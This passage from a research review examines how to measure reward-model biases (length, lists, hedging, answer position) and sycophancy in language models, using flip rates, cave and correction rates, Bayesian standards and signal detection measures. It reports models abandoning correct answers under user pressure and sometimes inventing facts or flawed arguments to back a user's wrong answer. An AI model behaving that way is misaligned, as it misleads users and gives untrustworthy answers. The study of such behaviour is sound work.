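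Miscalibration combines systematic bias with other kinds of disagreement, so it needs careful interpretation. Two judges who each choose the list 89.5% of the time, but whose choices on individual pairs are unrelated, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Miscalibration for structure is therefore low mostly because people and the reward models both almost always chose the list. For jargon, unrelated choices at the two observed rates would disagree on 49% of pairs. The actual figure was slightly higher, so knowing which version people preferred in a particular pair would hardly help predict the reward models' choice.

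Some disagreement also comes from unreliable human verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Random votes would average 75%, or slightly less if raters sometimes called a tie. Agreement was 85.7% on vagueness, but only 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. On those last two features, even a model that perfectly matched people's underlying preferences would often disagree with the majority of three. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly below people's, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The gap between model skew and human skew is therefore a better measure of systematic bias than the disagreement rate.

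In every pair, the version with more of the feature is a first rewrite and the other is a second, so anything that the second rewrite loses or improves counts as an effect of the feature. Producing the version with less of the feature first in half of the pairs would have cancelled this error. The paper's appendix also prints the same instruction for undoing list structure as for undoing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, the plainer answers in the structure test may have kept much of their formatting.

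### When the human majority leans too

A more basic objection to using people as the reference is that they may share the reward model's bias. Most of the raters in this test were online workers, like many of the people who supply preference labels. If both groups reward lists because lists look thorough, the reward model will have learned the same bias, and the test won't detect it. The result for list structure is therefore consistent either with lists being better or with raters and models sharing a bias.

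People seem to have biases of this kind. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a language model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Confident wording also had a strong effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that raters may similarly take a confidently stated claim as more likely to be true, and complex language as a sign of a knowledgeable writer.

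*JudgmentBench* (2026) examined length in human comparisons of better and worse answers. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to be longer than the better ones and asked returning raters to judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better answers. They caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, because length and quality may be inherently connected.

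In the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version only a third of the time. This is probably because they saw the same answer with and without extra words, which makes padding easy to notice. Two answers in preference data usually differ in many ways, so a rater can easily mistake length for substance.

The reward models' training data shows a similar difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time. For list structure, the figure was 65.5%. The models' skew of 47.5% for jargon is closer to the 54.4% in the training labels than to the new raters' 20.9%, so the models may have learned it from the labels. But the labels can't establish whether the original raters liked jargon, because answers with technical terms may also have been more accurate.

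Comparing a reward model with a group of people therefore shows whether the model's judgement differs from that group's under those conditions. To find a bias that the group shares with the original raters, a tester needs a standard that doesn't depend on either group's preferences.

### Holding correctness fixed

Mathematics and factual questions provide such a standard, because a right answer stays right when someone makes it longer or more hesitant. Fein and colleagues used this standard to test five public reward models. Four were recent and among the stronger ones available: AllenAI-Llama-8B and three from the Skywork family. The fifth was an older model from 2023, based on DeBERTa.

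To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model attempt a set of school mathematics problems 100 times each. For each problem, they kept one right solution and one wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The language model then expanded the right solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often whether the right one is short or long.

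| Reward model | Right answer concise | Right answer expanded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length, but usually chose the right one when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the right solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. A test only for a preference for long answers would have detected the bias in the older model but missed the opposite bias in the other four. Averaging over the models would also obscure these opposite effects, since the mean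 change is only about −5 points.

The older model's result is hard to explain without a preference for length, but the newer models' results could have causes other than a penalty on length. A 477-word solution may be harder to follow, and a reward model that is less sure the solution is right will choose it less often over the wrong one. Difficulty would push accuracy towards 50%, and the accuracy of all four newer models fell towards 50% but not below it. The expansion may also have introduced mistakes, since the researchers describe checking the solutions before it but not after. Expanding the wrong solution instead would help separate these explanations. If the models penalize length, they should then choose the concise right solution more often than before, whereas added difficulty should again make them less accurate.

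The uncertainty test doesn't require a language model to rewrite the answers. Fein and colleagues took questions from four benchmarks and gave each answer in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging can lower a right answer's score, but never below that of a wrong answer.

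When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged right answer over the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

A reward model's preference for direct answers could still reflect knowledge, because an answer it can identify as right does not need hedging. To check this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the model scored the right answer above the wrong one when neither was hedged. Where it did not, it had in effect treated the right answer as wrong, and should have scored the hedged version of that answer above the direct one. The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the direct version of the right answer, for two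 of the benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers).

| Reward model | MMLU, model knows | MMLU, model doesn't know | PlausibleQA, model knows | PlausibleQA, model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1% | 48.6% | 71.1% | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 82.3% |
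| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 23.5% |

On MMLU, the Skywork models preferred the direct version almost every time, whether or not they knew the answer. Difficulty can't explain this, because the preference would then weaken or reverse on questions the model got wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B showed such a reversal on PlausibleQA, where it usually preferred the hedged version of answers it had judged wrong. The same model can therefore respond sensibly to hedging on one kind of question and be strongly biased on another.

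A related test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the right answer and recorded which version each of five reward models scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the confidence a model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer was highest for Skywork-Llama-8B, at 0.35, and practically zero for the DeBERTa model.

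Both tests of confidence rely on a few fixed phrases. This makes the change easy to control, but the result may partly reflect the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" rather than hedging in general. Testing several different hedges would show how broadly the result applies.

The position test changes even less, because the researchers kept the same answer options in the question and only moved the right one. On multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 points for the DeBERTa model on mathematics. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, the DeBERTa model was more accurate if the right one came last, while the newer models were generally more accurate if it came first. Differences in content can't explain these results, since the options stay the same. The next section covers the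 study's remaining test of this kind, in which the user suggests an answer, along with other tests of sycophancy.

### What rewriting cannot hold fixed

Length is harder to change by itself than order. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with an answer stating that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, mentions resistance training, and adds that exercise lowers cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. A reward model that prefers the longer version may be responding to the extra words or to the extra information, and only a preference for the extra words would be a bias. Fein and colleagues expanded solutions using an instruction to add explanation and context, which creates the same problem.

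In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its information, using GPT-4 as the judge. Asking for more detailed answers raised the win rate, and asking for concise ones lowered it. The researchers also lengthened answers without adding information, by repeating the same text three times. These answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, which suggests that GPT-4 favoured long answers largely for the information in them. But repetition is an obvious defect, so the experiment doesn't rule out a preference for less conspicuous padding.

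Rewriting twice helps only if the second rewrite keeps the information that the first one added. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the original is a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, including "smaller form factors available". The longer rewrite explains what this means, and raises the score from 0.134 to 0.174. The shortened rewrite keeps part of the explanation and scores 0.163. The apparent effect of length falls from 0.040 to 0.010 when the longer rewrite is compared with the shortened one instead of the original, because both rewrites contain most of the added information. If the second rewrite had removed the explanation, the test would have counted the explanation's effect on the score as an effect of length.

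Some features are even harder to separate from content. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o turn a positive answer negative, a list of what a criminal justice degree can do became a list of what it can't do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. The negative version no longer answers the question, so the large difference between the two rewrites doesn't measure a preference for cheerful wording. Only the negative rewrite has this side effect, so the double rewrite can't cancel it.

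How much a tester should hold fixed depends on the purpose of the test. *Text-Transport* (2023) distinguishes the natural effect of a feature, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it, from the isolated effect, which excludes them. For instance, optimism usually comes with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what optimism would look like without it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the isolated effect by averaging over the same range of surrounding text with and without the feature. The isolated effect better shows whether a reward model favours length for its own sake. The natural effect may better predict what optimization will do, since a policy that learns to write longer answers will usually add content as well.

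A tester also needs to know how much the model reacts to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not enough to show gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted change with a paraphrase that alters a similar amount of text. With this comparison, they still found a small gender bias in another task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies.

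The direction of the score change also matters. *DynaCF* (2026) strips an answer of surface features such as formatting and verbosity, and measures how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes, ignoring whether the lead grows or shrinks. This can show that a reward model is unstable, but not that it consistently favors or penalizes those features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a stricter check. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. A rewriter that polishes every answer it edits would tend to raise both scores, so it would usually fail the second half of the check.

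To test for length bias, a tester can also compare a short answer with two longer versions, one that adds information and one that adds padding. A short answer to the price question is that the final price is 4% lower. One longer version could add that the 20% cut applies to the raised price, so it takes off more than the rise put on. Another, of the same length, could add only that percentages are common in shops and deserve careful thought. If a reward model scores the explanation above the short answer but doesn't score the padded version above it, the model is probably rewarding information. If it prefers both longer versions by a similar margin, and a matched paraphrase of the short answer scores no higher than the original, it is probably rewarding length.

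## Yielding to the user or correcting a mistake

Tests for sycophancy usually edit the conversation rather than the answers, which were what the tests in the previous section mostly edited. The tester either adds a user's opinion or suggested answer to a question, or has the user object after the model answers, sometimes with only "Are you sure?". The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change.

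A flip rate alone can't show sycophancy. If a model changes 30 of its 100 answers after an objection, it may have dropped 30 correct answers to please the user, or it may have corrected 20 mistakes and made 10 new ones. SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, reports changes to correct answers and changes to incorrect answers separately, but counts both in its overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, criticizes SycEval for putting warranted and unwarranted changes under one label.

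Some answers would have changed by chance even without the objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens in eleven commercial models by replaying each conversation with only the objection deleted. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems in these replays. Subtracting this rate from the flip rate with the objection gives the effect of the objection itself.

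The control conversation has to include the model's first answer, because models tend to keep an answer that is visible in the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had the model Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden. Averaged over several kinds of advice, the model changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. A tester who assumes that an unsure model answers again without being influenced by its first answer will therefore expect too many changes, and may overlook real sycophancy.

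Even the changes that an objection causes may be reasonable, since a model that was almost undecided should need little evidence to switch.

### Keeping only the questions a model knows

One remedy is to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without the user's suggestion. For each of the five reward models from the previous section, Fein and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model scored the correct option highest, since a user's guidance could reasonably sway a model that couldn't identify the answer itself. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

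| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal model would accept 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of correct ones. All five models accepted many wrong suggestions on questions they had just answered correctly. The DeBERTa model accepted wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones, probably because it didn't know many of the answers. The filter keeps every question a model answered correctly, including those it guessed.

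Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess correctly on a quarter of the other 40%, or 10% of the whole set. The filter then keeps the 70% of questions that the model answered correctly, and one in seven of those is a lucky guess. If the model never gives up an answer it knows but accepts every suggestion when it is guessing, the test will show it yielding on 14% of "known" questions, even though it changed only its guesses. If a weaker model knows 20% of the answers, half of the questions that pass the filter are lucky guesses. The filter can therefore make weak models look more sycophantic than strong ones.

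If the guesses are independent, asking each question twice and requiring both answers to be correct cuts the share of lucky guesses from 14% to 4%, and requiring three correct answers cuts it to 1%. But a model that picks option B whenever it is unsure will guess right every time if B is correct. Reordering the options exposes this habit, though not a habit of picking the longest option. Asking for a short written answer instead of a letter, as Blank and colleagues did, makes lucky guesses much rarer.

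In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times, and counted a model as certain if it always chose the same option. The user then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched an average of 10.1% of the time when certain and 37.6% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis questions, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. Uncertainty clearly matters, but it doesn't explain most of the switching in this test. Across the four sets of questions, leaving out the uncertain cases lowered the average switch rate by only two to three percentage points.

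Guo and colleagues attribute all the remaining switches to training after pretraining, which goes beyond their evidence because they didn't test any base models. They also didn't require the first answer to be correct, but the suggested option was always wrong, so none of the switches could have corrected a mistake.

A strict filter removes the questions on which the model could go either way, and an earlier section showed that biased feedback changes behaviour most on these questions. Huang and Zhang asked their models to judge 240 short moral stories, 21 times each. A user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where a model's answers varied than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 17.5 points on the unanimous stories and 91.7 points on the ten where its answers varied. A rate based only on known answers is therefore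 a cautious estimate, because it leaves out changes that uncertainty could justify, including some that biased feedback may have caused.

### Counting corrections as well

A tester can keep the questions a model got wrong and use them to see whether it corrects itself. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The cave rate $k$ is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons, and the correction rate $c$ is the share of wrong answers that it corrects.

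If the model's first answers have accuracy $a$, the objection costs it $ak$ in correct answers and gains it $(1-a)c$. The change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

This is positive when $(1-a)c$ is greater than $ak$, which rearranges to:

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}$$

For example, Qwen3-4B answered 660 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. When allowed a long reply to the objection, it had a cave rate of 13.6% and a correction rate of 43.2%. It therefore lost about 90 correct answers and corrected about 147 wrong ones, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. Its break-even accuracy is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. At the same rates, objections would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points on an easier set where it got 90% right.

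A useful baseline for the rule is a model that ignores its first answer and draws another from the same distribution. It will be just as accurate on average the second time, so it breaks even however many answers it changes. If a model's accuracy rises by more than chance would explain, its second attempt must have been better in some way than a fresh draw.

In Lee's experiment, reply length made a large difference. The table gives the length limits in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

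| Model and questions | Reply limit | Cave rate | Correction rate | Accuracy change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
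| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

A short limit on reply length mainly prevents corrections. Qwen3-4B seems to benefit from objections when its replies can run to 1,024 tokens, but not when they are limited to 96. The gains are statistically clear for the two Qwen models with long replies, but not for OLMo-2-7B.

It is less clear that the objection caused these gains. The models had to give their first answers without written reasoning, so the reply to the objection was their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't include a neutral request to answer again with the same room for reasoning, which might have produced many of the same corrections.

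Caving is still a fault when the net effect is a gain. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. The net effect in practice also depends on which answers users challenge, so the $a$ in the formula should be the accuracy of those answers. Even a model that caves easily will become more accurate if users mostly object to real mistakes, but it could become much less accurate if they object whenever an answer contradicts a popular belief, as on the price question.

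Counting both directions also shows when a method meant to reduce sycophancy has only made a model less likely to change its answers. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which reduced its cave rate from 6.1% to zero but also reduced its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%. Fein and colleagues tried a related adjustment on reward models. They couldn't reduce the acceptance of wrong suggestions without making the models less likely to accept correct ones or causing other problems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise warns that reducing sycophancy can make models generally less responsive to context.

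A model should resist pressure and respond to evidence, so it makes sense to test both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a bare objection when the model's first answer is correct and relevant evidence when the answer is wrong. This is closer to what users need than using the same challenge for every answer. But if the model changes its answer more often in one case than in the other, the difference may come from the message as well as from the correctness of the first answer. Both rates also depend on how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it changes its answer. The next section shows how to separate these two factors.

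### Separating the objection from the suggested answer

A user who says "I think you're wrong, it's Paris" has both objected and supplied an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two parts separately. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different user messages.

| User's message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
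|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer the user states, and that the user's stance hardly matters. This is right for corrections, since the model corrected most of its mistakes when the user named the right answer, with or without an objection, and none when the user only asked again. The pattern held across other models and question sets, where asking again corrected 0 to 11 answers out of 200 and objecting with the right answer corrected 48 to 116.

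The conclusion doesn't fit what happened to the model's correct answers. The model abandoned 71 of them after an objection that named no answer, compared with 5 when the user only asked again. In Lee's terms, the bare objection produced a cave rate of 60% and a correction rate of 15%, so it would raise accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy were below about 20%. The objection led the model to change its answers without helping it find the right ones. The requests to answer again also asked for brief replies, which may have left the model little chance to correct itself.

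The corrections are also weak evidence of good judgement, because the model treated right and wrong suggestions almost alike. When the user just named an answer, the model gave up 65% of its correct answers if the user's answer was wrong, and corrected 70% of its mistakes if the user's answer was right. A test in which the user only names right answers can't distinguish this compliance from an ability to learn from correction.

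A tester who changes two parts of a message at once can attribute the effect to the wrong one. SycEval found more caving when the user objected before the model had answered than afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder objections only the early version named an answer, so they wrote a late version that named one too. Across five combinations of model and question format, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, early objections caused less caving than late ones in three of the five combinations.

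Gupta and colleagues also found that a formatting instruction can affect the result. When they moved the instruction from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording, caving rose by 19 points in one model and fell by about 8 in another on the same 36 questions. They sampled 20 replies to each question. If a model caves a fifth of the time, a test that uses only its most likely reply will probably show no caving.

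The type of challenge can change which model looks most sycophantic. In Huang and Zhang's test with moral stories, some messages stated the opposite opinion and others disputed the model's answer without stating one. The model rankings for the two kinds of message were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opinion increased GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while a mild dispute increased it by 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding increases were 2.9 and 15.2 points. The rankings were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no, but part of that agreement may come from the format, because pressure made the models say "no" more often whatever the question.

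In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that stated opinions and bare challenges acted through different sets of attention heads in three open models, which supports testing the two separately. Attention heads are the components that carry information between different parts of a text. In one model, disabling a few of the heads that carry opinions removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and hardly affected accuracy when no opinion was present.

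### How much should an objection count?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a model should change its mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an adviser who is right with probability $q$ disagrees with the model. If the two make mistakes independently, the odds that the model is right become:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

A model that is 75% sure of its answer has odds of 3 to 1. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the odds should fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 56%, so the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 43%, and it should switch. More generally, the model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence.

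Kumaran and colleagues made this comparison with the latitude questions. They told Gemma 3 12B that another language model, the adviser, disagreed with it, and gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60% or 70%. Gemma should have switched answers whenever its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. When its own first answer was hidden, it switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77% for the 50% adviser, 92% for the 60% adviser and 96% for the 70% adviser. The questions had two options, so Gemma often followed an adviser that was no more accurate than a coin toss.

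Averaged over all the stated accuracies, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice. When Gemma's first answer was visible to it, its tendency to keep that answer more than offset the overreaction, and its confidence was slightly too high. A model's confidence can therefore be close to the Bayesian value because two errors nearly cancel. The adviser was a fictional language model, so the result shows oversensitivity to disagreement rather than a tendency to please the user.

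In ordinary conversation nobody knows how accurate the user is. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to a third party. A model that treats opinions as evidence should respond to both, so they count only the additional response to the user as sycophancy. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral.

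A third party's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log odds by 0.32. Attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.08, which would move a probability of 50% to 52%, so most of what would have counted as sycophancy in a simpler test was a response to any stated opinion. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in this comparison, a third party's opinion had no clear effect, but attributing it to the user added 1.16, enough to move 50% to 76%. Some extra trust in the user may still be reasonable, since users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

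Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final belief with the one that Bayes' rule implied from the model's own stated probabilities. This comparison needs no correct answer, so it also works for moral questions. Adding the user's opinion increased the error when a model had reacted too strongly to the evidence, but happened to bring the model closer to the Bayesian belief when it had reacted too weakly.

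Under this second measure, any change in response to the user's opinion counts as unjustified, even if the user is well informed, because the Bayesian belief is based only on the original evidence. The models were also inconsistent before anyone stated an opinion, with typical errors of about 20 to 45 percentage points, so an effect as small as the one in GPT-4o mini is hard to interpret.

### When the model reasons before answering

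Writing out its reasoning can help a model find mistakes, but it can also lead the model to argue for the user's answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six older models with and without written reasoning. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong answer the user had suggested, on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

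| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet became about twice as likely to accept the user's wrong suggestion. When models accepted a wrong suggestion after reasoning, they sometimes supported it with calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments. Testers therefore can't assume that a model reached its answer independently just because it shows detailed reasoning.

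*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models the answers of other models instead of a user's opinion. Unanimously wrong answers caused many more harmful changes than unanimously correct answers caused helpful ones. Asking the models to reason did not consistently reduce the harmful changes while preserving the helpful ones here either.

The written reply can still help distinguish reconsideration from deference. Huang and Zhang checked whether models showed any new calculations when a user disputed their answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15% of its replies when the user asked it to answer again without objecting, and in 70 to 91% after most of the polite challenges. The objection itself therefore seems to have prompted the model to check its work. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended with the correct answer.

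By contrast, when a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched in 98% of its replies without visible calculations, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one reply, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value. The flip rate alone would not show that Haiku was mostly deferring while the other model was mostly correcting mistakes.

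Showing a derivation can also make a model's mistake harder to correct. Huang and Zhang presented Sonnet 4.6 with a wrong answer as if the model had produced it, either with a derivation containing one corrupted step or with only the final value. When the user disputed the answer, the objection's effect was 29 to 41 percentage points smaller if the derivation was included. A model that keeps its answer after showing its work may therefore be repeating an error it hasn't rechecked.

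## Telling a shifted threshold from weaker ability

A model that agrees with too many false claims may be unable to recognize them, or it may recognize them fairly well and still agree too readily. Signal detection theory measures these two problems separately. It assumes that a judge has evidence for each claim and accepts the claim if the evidence is above a threshold. True claims usually produce more evidence than false ones, but the amounts overlap, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. Lowering the threshold makes the judge reject fewer true claims but accept more false ones, without improving its ability to tell them apart.

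### Sensitivity and criterion

Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Let $H$ be the share of true claims that a model accepts, and $FA$ the share of false claims that it accepts. Then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(FA)\right)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for true claims and the average for false ones. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative $c$ means the model leans towards accepting claims.

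| Model | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | d' | c | Accuracy, half the claims true | Accuracy, all claims false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% | 69% |
| Weaker ability | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |

The second model tells true claims from false ones as well as the first, but it is biased towards agreement. The third doesn't have this bias but is worse at telling them apart. In many sycophancy tests the user is always wrong, and the second and third models would get the same score on such a test.

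Adding true claims distinguishes these two models, but average accuracy can still hide a bias, as it did for the biased rater in the first section. A bias can even raise accuracy. If nine claims in ten are true, the second model in the table scores 91% and the first scores 84%.

For the same reason, a $c$ of zero isn't always the best threshold. A model with a $d'$ of 2 makes the fewest mistakes at a $c$ of −0.5 if about 73% of the claims it judges are true. A tester should therefore look at how $c$ changes when the user states an opinion, or after preference training, rather than treat every negative $c$ as systematic bias. Preference training can also change $d'$, as discussed in a later section.

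Two of the reward models in the previous section, DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B, accepted wrong suggestions at similar rates. Counting correct suggestions too gives DeBERTa a $d'$ of about −0.1 and AllenAI-Llama-8B a $d'$ of 2.4 with a $c$ of −1.4. AllenAI-Llama-8B could therefore tell correct suggestions from wrong ones but leaned heavily towards accepting suggestions of either kind. The same calculation works for Lee's cave and correction rates if giving up a wrong answer counts as a hit. On that measure, longer replies raised Qwen3-4B's $d'$ from 0.2 to 0.9.

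A model's confidence ratings can also contain useful evidence that its answers hardly show. In pilot work for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. None labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. The models also rated their confidence, and these ratings can be used to rank the messages from least to most likely to be AI. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked an AI message above a human one 69 to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold for answering "AI" would have helped it. GPT-5.4-mini did so only 20 to 34% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to rank human messages as more likely to be AI, which no change of threshold can correct.

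### When the two numbers mislead

The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false claims. Suppose its standard deviation is instead about 1.3 times as large for true claims. A cautious model might accept 50% of true claims and 2.3% of false ones, for a $d'$ of 2. If its threshold then falls until it accepts half of the false claims, and nothing else changes, it will accept 94% of the true ones. Its calculated $d'$ will fall to 1.56, and the tester will wrongly report a loss of ability.

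To check for this, a tester can treat different levels of the model's confidence as different thresholds and plot $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$. If the evidence follows normal curves, the points lie on a straight line, whose slope $s$ is the standard deviation for false claims divided by that for true ones. A slope of 1 means equal variance. Otherwise, a better measure of sensitivity is:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(H) - s\,z(FA)\bigr)$$

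In the example, $s$ is 0.78 and $d_a$ is 1.74 at both thresholds.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) measured slopes of 0.78, 0.91, 1.01 and 1.18 in four open models answering trivia questions, so equal variance was a good approximation for only some of them. These slopes describe the models' confidence in their own answers, so a test of user claims would need its own check.

The study's results also depended heavily on how answers were marked. An earlier version used an automatic scorer that often missed correct answers inside longer sentences, rejecting 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the marks lowered Mistral-7B's $d_a$ from 1.48 to 1.12 and moved the model from first to third of four on a related measure of how informative its confidence was.

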